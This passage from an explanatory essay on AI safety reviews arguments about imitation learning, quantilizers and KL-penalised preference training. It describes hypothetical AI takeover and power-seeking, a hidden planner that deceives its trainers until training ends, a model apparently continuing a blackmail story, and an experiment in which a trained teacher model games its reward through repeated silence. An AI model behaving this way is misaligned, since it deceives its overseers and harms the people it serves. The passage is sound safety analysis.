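Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper answers objections. David Krueger suggested that "achieve this goal as well as possible" may be a simpler description of some human behaviour than "achieve it as a person would". An imitator that settled on the simpler description might pursue the goal by inhuman means, such as seizing power. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to account for all of its data, and that a model in which people act like people nearly everywhere, but like perfect planners in a few special settings, would be more complicated. They add that no recorded human action looks like the kind of perfect planning that would include taking over the world.

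Evan Hubinger and others described how a hidden planner might form inside a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. It would behave as its developers wanted during training so as to survive, then pursue its own aims afterwards. Cohen and Hutter consider a version of this idea for imitators, in which the planner imitates people until training ends. They argue that some other part of the network would have to do the imitating, and the planner would only allow that part to operate. A constant value could do the same, so the planner would not improve accuracy, and training should gradually remove it. They are less confident in this argument than in their others because it depends on how the network is built.

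Another objection is that an imitator might treat its task as writing the origin story of a superintelligent AI. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of that author's story won't contain a plan that works. But authors do know how blackmail works, so this argument doesn't rule out a story with a workable blackmail plan. If Kutasov and colleagues are right, Claude was continuing that kind of story.

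In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, one commenter agreed with the conclusion but not the reasoning. The commenter argued that nobody has taken total control because nobody has been able to, so history can't show that people would refrain if they could. The commenter would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted 10 trillion dollars without others' broad consent, assuming they could get and spend it. In this view, imitators are safe because they will be no more powerful than people, and that reassurance would no longer hold if they became more powerful. Another participant replied that most people have little wish to take risks for more once they are comfortable, and that a good imitator would share this reluctance.

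Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and Dai, in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar problems. A model that imitates people but works much faster than they do, or has access no employee has had, may face choices where there is no sensible human behaviour to copy.

The critics' point about missing evidence is hard to answer, but it applies to extraordinary power. The dispute matters little for ordinary carelessness, because a faithful imitator is as careless as the people it copies, and Cohen and Hutter never claim otherwise.

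### Choosing from the best human-like actions

A compromise is to let a system choose the better actions from among those a person might take. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule for this in a 2016 paper on what she called quantilizers. A quantilizer starts with a set of actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them, ranks them by how well they serve the system's goal, and picks one at random from the top few per cent (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

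A quantilizer that keeps the top share q of actions can't make any action more than 1/q times as probable as it was for a person, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times as great. For example, if a person is equally likely to take any of 10,000 actions, one of which would be a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 1% picks at random from the best 100. If its goal doesn't account for the harm, the disastrous action may well be among those 100. Its probability would then rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, which is the limit however highly the action scores.

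Preference training has no such fixed limit. If the disaster's reward were 12β higher than every other action's, its probability would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 94% under the formula.

The guarantee is much less useful for common errors. With q = 1%, an action can become up to 100 times as probable, so the guarantee places no limit on actions that people take 2% of the time. If those actions are quick and careless and score best, the quantilizer will take only those actions. Setting q to 10% would cap them at 20%, but would also give up most of the benefit of selecting high-scoring actions.

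Repetition also weakens the protection. Taking an independent 1-in-100 risk 100 times gives a 63% chance of at least one disaster, compared with about 1% for a person facing the same 100 choices. MIRI notes that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games, and that much depends on how developers specify the human-like actions.

### Staying close to a learned imitator

The KL penalty in preference training keeps the new model close to an earlier model that learned to predict people, since developers don't have the true probabilities of human actions. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that the new model can stay close to this imitator and still act unlike the people it imitates.

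Suppose people never wipe a certain server, but the imitator's training data doesn't rule it out, so the imitator gives wiping the server a probability of 0.1%. The imitator is still almost perfect by the measure that pretraining uses. Reinforcement learning could then produce a model that wipes the server every time but diverges from the imitator by only ln 1000, or about 6.9. That model's divergence from people would be infinite, because it does something they never do.

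Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result for an idealised learner that considers every computable explanation of the demonstrators' behaviour and favours the simpler ones. Each explanation has a twin that makes the same predictions until some new kind of event occurs, then predicts actions that earn nearly the highest possible reward. Past data fit both equally well, because the event has never happened. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the twin's weight is at least 2^−20, or about a millionth, of the original's.

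A system trained for reward can therefore wait for the event and then follow the twin, at a total cost of about 20 bits of divergence. The general bound on this cost, apart from a factor for units, is

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)

K is the length of the shortest program that describes something. U is the reward, E is the new event, v is the level of reward to reach, ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. The bound doesn't depend on how long the system keeps acting afterward, or directly on how much human data the imitator saw. With more data, some events are no longer new, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows extraordinarily slowly. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

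They also ran an experiment in which a language model played a teacher in a written conversation and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. The base model Mixtral played the student. The teacher also had to stay close to Mixtral, and the researchers limited its total divergence over the conversation to either 10 or 20 nats.

The teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half marks, and when both stayed silent, many such replies fit into one conversation. Starting the silence used most of the divergence budget, but after a few empty turns Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing added almost no divergence. Training had exploited the model's tendency to repeat errors already in its context. Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of empty turns, so a small average divergence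 per token is not reassuring.

Another model compared the conversations and preferred the untrained teacher to the one with a budget of 20 in 89% of cases, and to the one with a budget of 10 in 85%. A divergence of 10 corresponds to behaviour the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers respond to a student's remarks with repeated silence even that often. They suggest this helps explain an earlier finding by Leo Gao and others that true quality rose and then fell as training pushed a model further towards a flawed reward.

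The experiment supports only part of the theory. In training, the model learned to stay silent, a simple behaviour that the imitator had failed to rule out. But the silence was an annoyance rather than a catastrophe, and the theorem concerns an ideal learner that nobody can build. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that systems at the time were too weak to show the full failure.

They propose a more pessimistic imitator, which keeps several plausible explanations of what people do and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. If people wipe the server 0.1% of the time under one explanation and never under another, the imitator gives that action a probability of zero. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. As long as the true explanation is among those it keeps, a model close to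 this imitator is at least as close to the people themselves. The imitator asks for help less often over time, but nobody yet has a practical way to build one.

Even a perfect pessimistic imitator would protect only against actions that people never take. If administrators skip the check before a deletion 2% of the time, every accurate explanation of their behaviour includes that 2%, and the imitator would learn to skip it almost as often. Removing the habit still requires a rater or a test that can tell a checked deletion from an unchecked one.
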